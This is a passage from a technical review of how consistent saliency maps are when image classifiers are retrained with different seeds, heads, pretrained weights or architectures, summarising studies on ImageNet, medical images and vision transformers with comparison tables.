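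The gap between Grad-CAM and the other methods is partly due to the measure. Standard Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so unrelated maps don't cancel when averaged. If every network gave every pixel a random score between 0 and 1, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, for an SNR of 1.7. Signed maps of pure noise would have an SNR of only about 0.18 with 30 networks, because averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √30. The SHAP maps are therefore better than noise, and the Grad-CAM maps are less exceptional than they look in the table. Woerl and colleagues also computed SSIM on four images and got a similar ranking of the methods, except that LIME did somewhat worse.

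SHAP's low SNR isn't necessarily a fault. Woerl and colleagues point out that a method that identifies exactly the features a model uses may also show more of the differences between models. In the maps they compared, the variation seemed to come partly from networks relying on different features of the same class and partly from background noise. For a photograph of a golf ball, two networks' gradients highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. They chose this example by hand for its variability, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The SNR also differed between classes but didn't correlate with the quality of the predictions, so a network's confidence doesn't indicate how repeatable its map is.

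### Which parts of training cause the variation

Woerl and colleagues tested how architecture affects the noise by training small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They varied the depth from one to four convolutional layers and the width from 4 to 128 feature maps, and trained 20 networks for each combination. The SNR increased with width, apparently as its square root, as expected if the network averages over many parallel paths. It decreased with depth, and the largest drop came from adding nonlinear steps, either ReLUs or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map.

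The best results came from linear networks whose training problem is convex, so it has no separate local minima where different runs could get stuck. Woerl and colleagues could not tell whether deep networks vary because they end in different minima or because they amplify small numerical differences. Other changes had less effect. Replacing batch normalization with instance normalization, another way of rescaling the values between layers, changed the average SNR from 0.694 to 0.702. A slower training schedule on Imagenette gave 0.79, so the main experiment's fast schedule was not the cause of the low values.

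Giving networks the same initial weights leaves most of the variation between their saliency maps in place. In a separate comparison, *Initialization Noise* reports an average SNR of 0.694 for ResNet18 networks with different initial weights and 0.830 for networks that all started from the same weights. The share of a map's squared size that varies between networks is 1/(1 + SNR²), or 67 percent in the first case and 59 percent in the second. Differences in the highlighted features were still visible when the initial weights were the same. Random choices during training, such as which images go into each batch, are enough to produce these differences.

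The balance is different for small networks on tables of numbers. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each group: the initial weights, the order of the batches, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In a fourth group, they varied all three. They trained a simple two-layer network on three tabular datasets and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They compared the most important 5 to 25 percent of features only for pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the input.

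On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally lowered the overlap most, and varying all the sources of randomness at once lowered it about as much. On the images, the source of randomness made much less difference, which fits the small gain Woerl and colleagues got from fixing the initial weights. Apicella and colleagues found the same general pattern with input gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, a method that covers parts of the input and records how the output changes.

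Chance agreement is an unlikely explanation for the weaker contrast on images. They suggest it because the top 10 percent of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, but two random selections of 10 percent share 10 percent of their members on average, however many features there are. Their other suggestion, that convolutional networks learn similar low-level features in every run, is more plausible, but the experiment can't test it because the image and tabular networks had different architectures.

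Apicella and colleagues kept only networks whose accuracy was within a given distance of the best in their group. Tightening this limit from 3 percentage points to 0.1 hardly changed the overlap between maps on the image datasets.

### Telling two networks apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured repeatability by training a second model on the saliency maps themselves. They took two trained versions of a network, computed maps for the same images from both, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to guess which network each map came from. If M is the accuracy of this classifier, the consistency score is

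$$C = 1 - \text{mean of } 2\,\lvert M - 0.5\rvert,$$

with the mean taken over pairs of networks. When the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and C is 1. When it always identifies the network, M is 1 and C is 0. Four convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave accuracies between 0.973 and 0.979. For M = 0.975, 2 × 0.475 = 0.95, so C is 0.05.

| Model | Data | Method | C | Implied average M |
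|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.065 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 0.219 | 0.89 |
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.944 | 0.53 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.333 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.168 | 0.92 |

In their abstract, Watson and colleagues report a consistency of about 33 percent for neural networks and 94 percent for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. The first figure is for networks that detect fluid in the lungs on X-rays, and the second is for a support vector machine (SVM) on a different task, classifying digits. Neural networks scored between 0 and 22 percent on the same digits, so the gap is even larger when the task is the same. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so different runs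 on the same data should reach nearly the same solution. The SVM's high score is therefore consistent with the high SNR of the convex networks that Woerl and colleagues trained.

C can be low even when the maps look alike. Suppose two networks produce identical maps, except that one always gives a corner pixel a slightly higher score than the other ever does. A classifier can tell the maps apart perfectly, so C is 0, although no viewer would notice the difference. Small shifts spread over many pixels have a similar effect. If the scores of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST image, vary independently and one network's scores are higher by 0.14 standard deviations at every pixel, the best linear classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.975, as high as in the digit experiment.

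The score can also miss large differences, because the classifier sees one map at a time and doesn't know which image it belongs to. Suppose one network relies on the left lung for half of the patients and on the right lung for the others, and a second network does the opposite. Their maps disagree for every patient, but each network produces the same mixture of left and right maps, so the classifier can only guess and C is 1. The score measures whether individual maps can be traced to the network that produced them, while SSIM, Spearman correlation and top-k overlap compare the networks' maps for each image.

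Watson and colleagues also used other measures, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 for the digit networks, which supports the conclusion that the SHAP values had different distributions. To find the source of the differences, they compared the layers of two retrained convolutional networks. The final layers were highly similar but the earlier layers were not, which would explain why the predictions agree while maps that depend on the whole network do not.

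Part of the disagreement between SHAP maps can come from SHAP itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that common versions of SHAP estimate the scores from random samples, so two runs on the same trained model can give different scores.

### Retraining on medical images

Arun and colleagues trained two InceptionV3 networks to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and two more to detect pneumonia. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one. The AUCs were 0.889 and 0.907 for collapsed lungs and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia. They also trained a DenseNet121 for each task, with AUCs of 0.909 and 0.927. All the networks started from ImageNet weights.

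Of eight methods, XRAI had the most repeatable maps by SSIM and SmoothGrad had the least repeatable. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them using Integrated Gradients. The last column of the table gives the average SSIM between one trained network's maps of randomly paired X-rays, which Arun and colleagues computed for a different test.

| Method and task | Two InceptionV3 networks | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | Random pairs of X-rays, one network |
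|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, collapsed lung | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

For collapsed lungs, two XRAI maps of the same X-ray from retrained networks were hardly more similar than two maps of different patients from one network. SmoothGrad scored below this different-patient level on both tasks (0.176 against 0.314 for collapsed lungs), so by this measure, retraining the network changed the map more than switching patients did. XRAI on pneumonia is the clearest success in the table, a little over halfway from the different-patient level to perfect agreement. But XRAI maps also stayed similar when Arun and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, so some of this repeatability may arise because the maps depend only weakly on the weights.

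Changing the architecture usually reduced agreement further. For pneumonia, each of the eight methods produced more similar maps for the two InceptionV3 networks than for InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. For collapsed lungs, SmoothGrad and its combination with Integrated Gradients showed the reverse. With only two InceptionV3 networks per task, it's impossible to know how much the results would change with another pair.

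The choice of measure also matters here. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used Spearman correlation in a shorter study of the pneumonia data, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*. They found that Grad-CAM maps, not XRAI maps, were the most similar across architectures.

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, compared maps by anatomical region instead of by pixel. They trained networks to recognize glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the back of the eye. They divided each photograph into the background and six sectors of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. For each map, they kept the pixels scoring above 75 percent of the maximum and calculated the share in each of the seven regions. The 148 test images gave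 1,036 shares per network, which they compared by Spearman correlation.

They trained each of four architectures five times, leaving out a different fifth of the training images each time. The median correlations between the five versions were mostly between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception, with some values above 0.5. Between different architectures, the average correlation was only about 0.125. Even the broad location of the highest scores was hard to reproduce. Some of the variation between versions may come from the different training images as well as from retraining, because any two of the five training sets shared only three quarters of their images.

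Sigut and colleagues caution against blaming the saliency methods for these low correlations. If several areas of the eye contain enough information to separate healthy from diseased eyes, networks can learn to use different areas and perform equally well, in which case even faithful maps will differ. For the same reason, a doctor can't infer from one network's map that only the highlighted sector shows signs of the disease.

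Networks with equal performance can also make different predictions. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and compared three that all had an AUC of 85 percent. One network correctly classified a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999, while another classified it as a mole with a confidence of 0.996. The second network's maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which have no medical meaning. The difference between the maps is useful because it suggests a probable reason for the error.

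Young and colleagues found that SSIM varied by an average of 20 percent between the three networks, for both Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP. They also ran each method twice on the same network and image. Grad-CAM gave identical maps, but the Kernel SHAP maps had an SSIM of 0.92, so sampling noise could account for up to 8 of the 20 percentage points. The 30 networks also differed in training images and in settings such as the learning rate, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed.

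All three medical studies started from ImageNet weights and then trained the whole network or most of it. When Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the backbone frozen and retrained only the head, agreement was much higher, with an average correlation of about 0.85 between LIME maps.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, which it updates at each layer. A separate class token collects the information for the final prediction. Patch decoding produces a map without gradients by applying the final classification step, which normally uses the class token, to every patch token and recording the score for the predicted object. People often expect the patches that contain the object to score highest.

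Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found that the map can also be inverted, with higher scores for the background than for the object. Training conditions can determine whether this happens. In a standard ViT-B/16 network, the object scored higher than the background in 98.4 percent of images. When the same architecture was trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose error stays low when they change slightly, the object scored higher in only 6.4 percent. Poor performance does not explain the inversion, since almost all of the classifiers they tested had an accuracy above 88 percent.

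In controlled experiments, Schaffer and colleagues found that the task and the data affect how likely a training run is to end with a normal or an inverted map, but don't fully determine which one results. With the same set-up, one run can therefore end with a normal map and another with an inverted one. They also proved that a one-layer toy transformer can implement the best possible classification rule with infinitely many sets of weights, some of which produce normal maps and some inverted ones.

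This variation is more extreme than a shift from a dog's ears to its muzzle, but the result doesn't directly apply to gradient-based maps. Patch decoding uses values from inside the network, so unlike input gradients and Integrated Gradients, it can change even if the outputs stay the same for every input. Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers to future work, so their SNR values apply only to convolutional networks.

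### Averaging over images

Conclusions about a whole dataset can be much more repeatable than the map of one image. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network 20 times to predict age group and sex from brain scans, each time on a different random selection of 10,000 people. They added up the gradient-based scores within each region of a standard brain atlas and averaged the totals over people. Most regions' scores fell within a narrow range across the 20 runs, apart from a few outliers. The average scores also correlated at 0.92 with those from a method that hides one brain network at a time and records the drop in the predicted probability.

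Averaging across people helps here because the scans were aligned to a common atlas, so each region is in the same place for everyone. Averaging cancels differences between networks that vary from person to person. But the shared anatomy alone could also keep the averages stable. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the stability comes from learning.

Other dataset-level results are similar. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares models through correlations between the scores of image regions, and most of these correlations were highly stable when ResNet50 and InceptionV3 were retrained with different seeds. *CASE* (2025) ranks saliency methods by how much their maps differ between classes, and the ranking was the same across five DenseNet-201 networks trained with different seeds.

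A related approach measures how the model's output responds to a change in the input. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. A score based on removing parts of the video varied one-eighth as much across training seeds as the overlap between the saliency map and an expert's outline of the heart chamber.

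### Averaging over networks

For a single image, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many independently trained networks. The mean map μ stays the same, while the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks raises the SNR about 5.5-fold and averaging 50 raises it about 7-fold. For the input gradient of ResNet18 on Imagenette, averaging 30 networks raises the SNR from 0.589 to about 3.2.

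The number of networks needed depends on the method. If two research groups each averaged explanations from n networks of their own, the expected cosine similarity of their averages would be n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²). To reach 0.9 with ResNet18 on Imagenette, each group would need about 26 networks for input gradients and about 60 for SHAP. Training compute rises in proportion to the number of networks. Woerl and colleagues call their simple averaging inefficient and suggest last-layer Grad-CAM where retraining takes too much compute, but warn that its remaining variation could still matter in critical applications.

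Small ensembles may not be enough to make saliency maps consistent. In experiments by Watson and colleagues, an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks had a consistency score of 0.337, compared with 0.333 for single networks. Averaging three maps reduces the noise by a factor of only 1.7, and the consistency score is sensitive to small differences.

For input gradients and Integrated Gradients, the average of several networks' maps is exactly the map of a combined model that averages their logits, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Because it explains the combined model rather than any single network, an averaged map suits a researcher studying the data or a hospital that uses the combined model, but not an auditor of one network.

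Averaging preserves the effects of whatever the networks share, such as their architecture, training settings and any bias in the dataset. If all 30 networks rely on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, the average shows the marker more clearly than any single map. Averaging also preserves the limitations of the attribution method, including gradients that vanish where the output is flat.

The average can also hide disagreement. If half of the networks rely on a dog's ears and the other half on its muzzle, the averaged map highlights both at medium strength, although no network uses both. Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend publishing an averaged map with either its standard deviation across networks or the share of networks that rank each feature among their most important. In the dog example, the ears and the muzzle would each have a share of 50 percent.

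## Switching pretrained weights or network architecture

Popular architectures such as ResNet-50 have many sets of pretrained weights. Two sets can differ in their training images, objective or recipe, so switching between them usually changes more than a new random seed does.

The effect on the saliency map depends on how a project uses the weights. It may replace a finished classifier with another release of the same architecture, put a new head on a frozen backbone, or fine-tune the backbone, which means continuing to train all its weights on the new task. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers that the backbone passes to the head, the chain rule splits the input gradient into two factors:

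$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_m}\cdot\frac{\partial a_m}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first factor comes from the head and the second from the backbone.

| Switch | Backbone factor and feature maps | Head factor |
|---|---|---|
| Another release of the same classifier | Change | Changes |
| New head on a frozen backbone | Stay the same | Changes |
| Fine-tuning from other starting weights | Change, although both networks learn the same task | Changes |
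| Another architecture | Change, often with the number of feature maps and the size of their grid | Changes |

### Another release of the same classifier

Two releases of an ImageNet classifier predict the same thousand classes, so an analyst can explain the same logit in both. Their layers have the same shape, but the learned contents don't correspond. Feature map 12 might respond to fur in one release and to wheels in the other. (Versions of a network for different software frameworks can also have different weights.)

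In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) compared 13 networks, including four versions of ResNet-50. Three of these versions, C1, C2 and D, came from newer training recipes with more data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that let the network keep at least 90 percent of the probability it gave the class on the full image when everything else was blurred. They then removed patches from these sets and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the full-image probability.

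| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, C1 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 592 |
| ResNet-50, C2 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ResNet-50, D | 9.9 | 6.0 | 332 |
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |

The original ResNet-50 is closer to VGG19, a different architecture, than to any newer version of ResNet-50 in the number and size of its sufficient sets of patches. The newer versions can recognize an object from fewer patches and from more alternative combinations. This is a problem for saliency maps because a single heatmap can't show eleven alternative sets separately.

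The figures are averages over 5,000 photographs, so they don't show whether two releases rely on the same patches of a particular photograph. Computing Grad-CAM for the same logit in both releases and comparing the maps image by image would test this directly, without any training.

### A frozen backbone with a new head

A new head changes only the weights of the feature maps, but that can move the brightest part of the saliency map. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and feature map A¹ is bright on the cat and A² on the dog. The head receives their averages, a₁ and a₂, and computes a cat logit of 2a₁ and a dog logit of 2a₂. A second head adds 3a₂ to both, which gives 2a₁ + 3a₂ and 5a₂. The difference between the logits is 2a₁ − 2a₂ for both heads, so the softmax probabilities are identical. But the Grad-CAM map for the cat logit changes from 2A¹ to 2A¹ + 3A², up to a constant factor,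 and is now brightest on the dog.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, point out that this works for any linear head followed by softmax. If w_c is the weight vector for class c, adding the same vector Δw to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{(w_c+\Delta w)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+\Delta w)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}}.$$

They built two such heads for the same backbone and computed LRP maps for a composite of several pictures, each of a different class. The picture of the class being explained received 65.7 percent of the positive scores with one head and 11.9 percent with the other.

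Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both heads. Under plain gradient descent, its updates to the class vectors sum to zero, which leaves their average at its random starting value. This average is small when there are many classes, so the shift should differ much less between two ordinarily trained heads than between the constructed pair.

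Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so raising every logit increases the loss. Gairola and colleagues found that heads trained this way produced maps that located objects better, with both supervised and self-supervised backbones and with both convolutional networks and transformers. They conclude that how the head was trained mattered much more than the pretraining scheme, even though the head holds less than a tenth of the weights. But heads trained with the two losses also learn different functions, so better localization could mean that the head uses different evidence, not that the map describes the head more faithfully.

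### Six frozen backbones for one task

The heads in the image-authenticity study by Re Depaolini and Hasson have a single output and no softmax, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. The study measured agreement both within and across backbones, using a public dataset of 2,400 AI-generated images, each rated for authenticity by 25 people. The researchers removed 1,033 images whose prompts asked for unrealistic content, such as illustrations, leaving 1,367.

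Five of the backbones (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3) were pretrained on labelled images. The sixth, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. The researchers split the images anew for each of a backbone's ten heads, using 70 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They compared the maps on 138 test images.

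The table gives the average correlation between a head's predictions and the human ratings, before and after removing the effect of image quality, and then the agreement between the ten heads' maps. The IoU is for the top 5 percent of pixels, where the value expected by chance is about 0.03.

| Backbone | Correlation with ratings | Same, quality removed | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU | LIME correlation | LIME IoU |
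|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

For four of the six backbones, the Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical across heads. This result is more likely because each backbone was frozen and gave all ten heads the same feature maps. For VGG16, the maps correlated at 0.99 although the heads' predictions correlated at only 0.84, which suggests that the shared feature maps influenced the pattern more than the heads' learned weights did. Comparing these maps with maps from untrained heads on the same backbones would show how large the difference in influence is.

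DenseNet161's lower agreement may come from the choice of Grad-CAM layer. That layer supplies only 48 of the 2,208 feature maps that reach the head, so two heads can make similar predictions while weighting those 48 differently. This explanation doesn't apply to EfficientNetB3, which also had low agreement.

The VGG results show that a map can be repeatable even when the model has learned something other than what the researcher wants to study. People's ratings of authenticity and quality correlated at 0.84, and VGG16's predictions correlated with the quality ratings at 0.61. If VGG16 had tracked quality alone, its predictions would correlate with authenticity at about 0.84 × 0.61 = 0.51, and the actual correlation was 0.54. For Barlow Twins, the same calculation gives 0.50, well below the actual 0.62. The VGG heads therefore predicted authenticity almost entirely through quality, yet their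 Grad-CAM maps were among the most consistent.

Re Depaolini and Hasson compared backbones by averaging each backbone's ten Grad-CAM maps for each image and computing the Spearman correlation between the averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between heads, so low agreement suggests that the backbones themselves produce different maps. The correlations varied widely between images but were low to moderate on average, far below those between maps from the same backbone. Maps from the four backbones outside the VGG family tended to correlate positively with one another, while the VGG maps differed from the rest. This difference could come partly from the last convolutional layer, whose grid is finer in a VGG network than in a ResNet.

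The other two methods don't depend on this grid, and their maps agreed even less across backbones. Pixel masking blacks out squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel and records the average drop in the predicted rating. Its correlations between backbones were close to zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19. Pixel masking takes so long that the researchers used only one head per backbone, so differences between heads may have lowered these correlations. LIME's correlations were also low, and the VGG pair again had the highest. LIME's maps are weaker evidence, because the linear models behind them explained only 44 to 60 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions.

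The six backbones differ in both pretrained weights and architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. ResNet152 and Barlow Twins are the closest to a controlled pair, but they differ in both depth and training objective.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the predictions of all 60 heads, which raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single backbone in that test. Pixel masking can explain this combined model, but takes several hours per image. LIME is faster, but its maps correlated with the masking maps at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

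### Whether architectures use the same evidence

Two networks' maps can differ even if both mark evidence that either network could use. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues blurred a photograph completely, restored its pixels in the order of importance given by one network's map, and recorded how quickly a second network's confidence rose. If both networks respond to the same features, the second network's confidence should rise quickly.

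Traditional convolutional networks responded best to each other's pixels, as did transformers, while ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a transformer-inspired design, fit neither group. Transformers trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, a procedure called distillation, were closer to the convolutional group. Distillation also reduced the average size of a sufficient set for the small transformer DeiT-S from 7.7 patches to 5.8, about the same as for the newer ResNet-50 versions. The low agreement between backbones in the authenticity study could therefore reflect real differences in the features they use, as well as noise in the maps.

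Comparisons of many architectures often vary pretraining along with design. *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues, 2024) compared LIME heatmaps from 12 networks trained to recognize facial expressions. For most expressions, the heatmaps fell mainly into two groups, one from shallow networks trained from scratch and one from deeper networks that started from ImageNet weights. Only the deep networks had pretrained weights, and all of them did, so either depth or pretraining could explain the grouping. Arun and colleagues avoided this problem in their chest X-ray study by starting both architectures from ImageNet weights, and agreement still usually fell when they changed the architecture.

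### Fine-tuning from different starting weights

In *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023) found that fine-tuning two networks on the same task made their internal features less alike when the networks started from different pretrained weights. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on seven medical datasets, starting from either ImageNet weights or weights from RadImageNet, a radiology dataset similar in size to ImageNet.

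They compared the two networks layer by layer with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of one network's feature maps that correlate most strongly with combinations of the other's. Two networks can therefore count as similar even if they hold the same information in different feature maps. By this measure, the fine-tuned networks were less similar than they had been before fine-tuning, and less similar than two networks with random weights.

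Their predictions, however, became more alike. The fine-tuned networks were both right or both wrong more often than they would have been if their mistakes were independent. For example, two networks that are each 90 percent accurate and make independent mistakes would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of images. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that both fine-tuned networks may have learned the same misleading cues.

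The study shows that networks with similar predictions can differ in the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines. It didn't compute saliency maps, and the Grad-CAM maps could still agree if different features respond to the same part of the image.

Fine-tuning can also greatly change a pretrained network. In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025), Zu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained transformers to classify skin lesions. The fine-tuned features generally scored below 0.45 in similarity to the original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A saliency map of the pretrained network is therefore a poor guide to the fine-tuned one.

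Srinivasan, Strodthoff and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Pretraining and Self-Supervision*, measured how the starting weights changed the saliency maps. They used four procedures to train ResNet-50 to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Two of the procedures included self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels. They computed LRP maps for 80 images on which experts had marked three kinds of lesion. The table shows the share of the squared scores that fell on each kind.

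| Training before the final task | Hard exudates | Haemorrhages | Microaneurysms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.436 |
| Retinal images, self-supervised | 0.234 | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.346 |
| ImageNet, supervised | 0.213 | 0.144 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.363 |
| Random map, for comparison | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.071 |

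The share for all lesions together varies only between 0.35 and 0.44, but its distribution across lesion types changes greatly. The network trained from scratch has almost all of its lesion score on hard exudates, which are large and bright. With self-supervised ImageNet weights, haemorrhages have the largest share, and even the tiny microaneurysms score well above the random map. A researcher using one of these networks to learn which lesions indicate the disease would therefore get an answer that depended on the starting weights. The networks that started from ImageNet weights were also more accurate, so some of the shift may reflect better learning of the task.

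### Pretraining objectives at similar accuracy

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, came closer to holding accuracy constant. They fine-tuned the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on four medical datasets, starting from either random weights or one of three sets of weights pretrained on ImageNet. One pretrained set came from supervised training to predict labels, one from DINO, a self-supervised method that trains a network to distinguish images without labels, and one from MAE, which trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. On each dataset, the three pretrained versions ended within 1.6 percentage points of each other in accuracy, while training from random weights always gave lower accuracy.

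The researchers compared three kinds of map. Grad-CAM uses gradients. An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the final layer, without using gradients. The Chefer method combines attention with gradients and passes relevance back through all the layers. Medical experts drew a box around the abnormality in 50 images per dataset, and the researchers counted how often the highest point of the map fell inside it. The table shows results for two of the datasets.

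| Task and measure | Random start | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps, accuracy | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Grad-CAM (gradients) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Attention map (no gradients) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Chefer method (both) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Bone abnormalities, accuracy | 70.2% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Grad-CAM (gradients) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
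| Attention map (no gradients) | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Chefer method (both) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

On the polyp images, the supervised and DINO networks have almost the same accuracy, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box for 38 percent of images with one network and 76 percent with the other. So for at least 38 percent of the images, one network's peak was inside the box and the other's was outside. The disagreement is probably larger, because the peaks can also be in different places when both are inside the box or both are outside it.

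No pretraining objective was best in every case. With attention maps, MAE had the highest score of the three pretrained networks on polyps and the lowest on bones. Chung and colleagues trained one network for each combination of dataset and starting weights, so some of these differences could come from variation between training runs.

An attention map can score well even when the network hasn't learned the task well. The randomly initialized network's map matched the best pretrained one on polyps. On images of an inflamed oesophagus, its map hit the box 98 percent of the time, although the network's accuracy was only 69 percent. Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes in the oesophagus and bone datasets were often large, which makes chance hits more likely.

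### Training from scratch and model size

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one initialised with ImageNet weights. They used photographs of pets, chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and chest X-rays showing collapsed lungs, and trained each network with three random seeds. To score a saliency map, they took as many of its brightest pixels as the annotated region contained and calculated what share fell inside the region. A random map's average score would be about the share of the image that the region covers.

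| Dataset | Region's share of image | Input gradient, scratch | Input gradient, pretrained | Grad-CAM, scratch | Grad-CAM, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.331 | 0.367 | 0.373 | 0.458 |
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.229 | 0.266 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Pretraining improved both methods on pets. On the COVID-19 images, it improved Grad-CAM but made the input gradient worse, so a researcher would draw opposite conclusions about the same two networks depending on the method used. For collapsed lungs, all the scores were close to chance, although the pretrained network had an AUC of 0.87.

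Cedro and Chlebus report no consistent advantage for pretraining, but the results differed between the two architectures tested. Of 60 statistical tests, 30 showed no significant difference, 15 favoured the pretrained network, and in the other 15 the network trained from scratch did as well or better. Most of those last 15 came from DenseNet-121, whose pretrained version had been trained on chest X-rays and failed to converge on two of the three datasets. The ResNet-50 results lean towards pretraining, with the pretrained network scoring higher in 8 of the 12 significant comparisons, although the differences were mostly small.

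Pretraining had a clearer effect when the researchers gave ten randomly chosen layers new random weights and recomputed the maps. The average absolute correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was about 0.41 for the network trained from scratch and about 0.10 for the pretrained network, so the pretrained network's maps depended more on the learned weights.

Larger networks weren't reliably better at locating the annotated regions. Cedro and Chlebus compared four sizes of ResNet, three of DenseNet and two of vision transformer in 90 tests. The largest network was best in 11, smaller ones did as well or better in 31, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. The effect of size also depended on the attribution method. On the COVID-19 images, the Grad-CAM score rose with DenseNet size, from 0.22 to 0.29 to 0.32, while the input gradient scored lowest for the largest DenseNet.

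## Switching the classification task or the output explained

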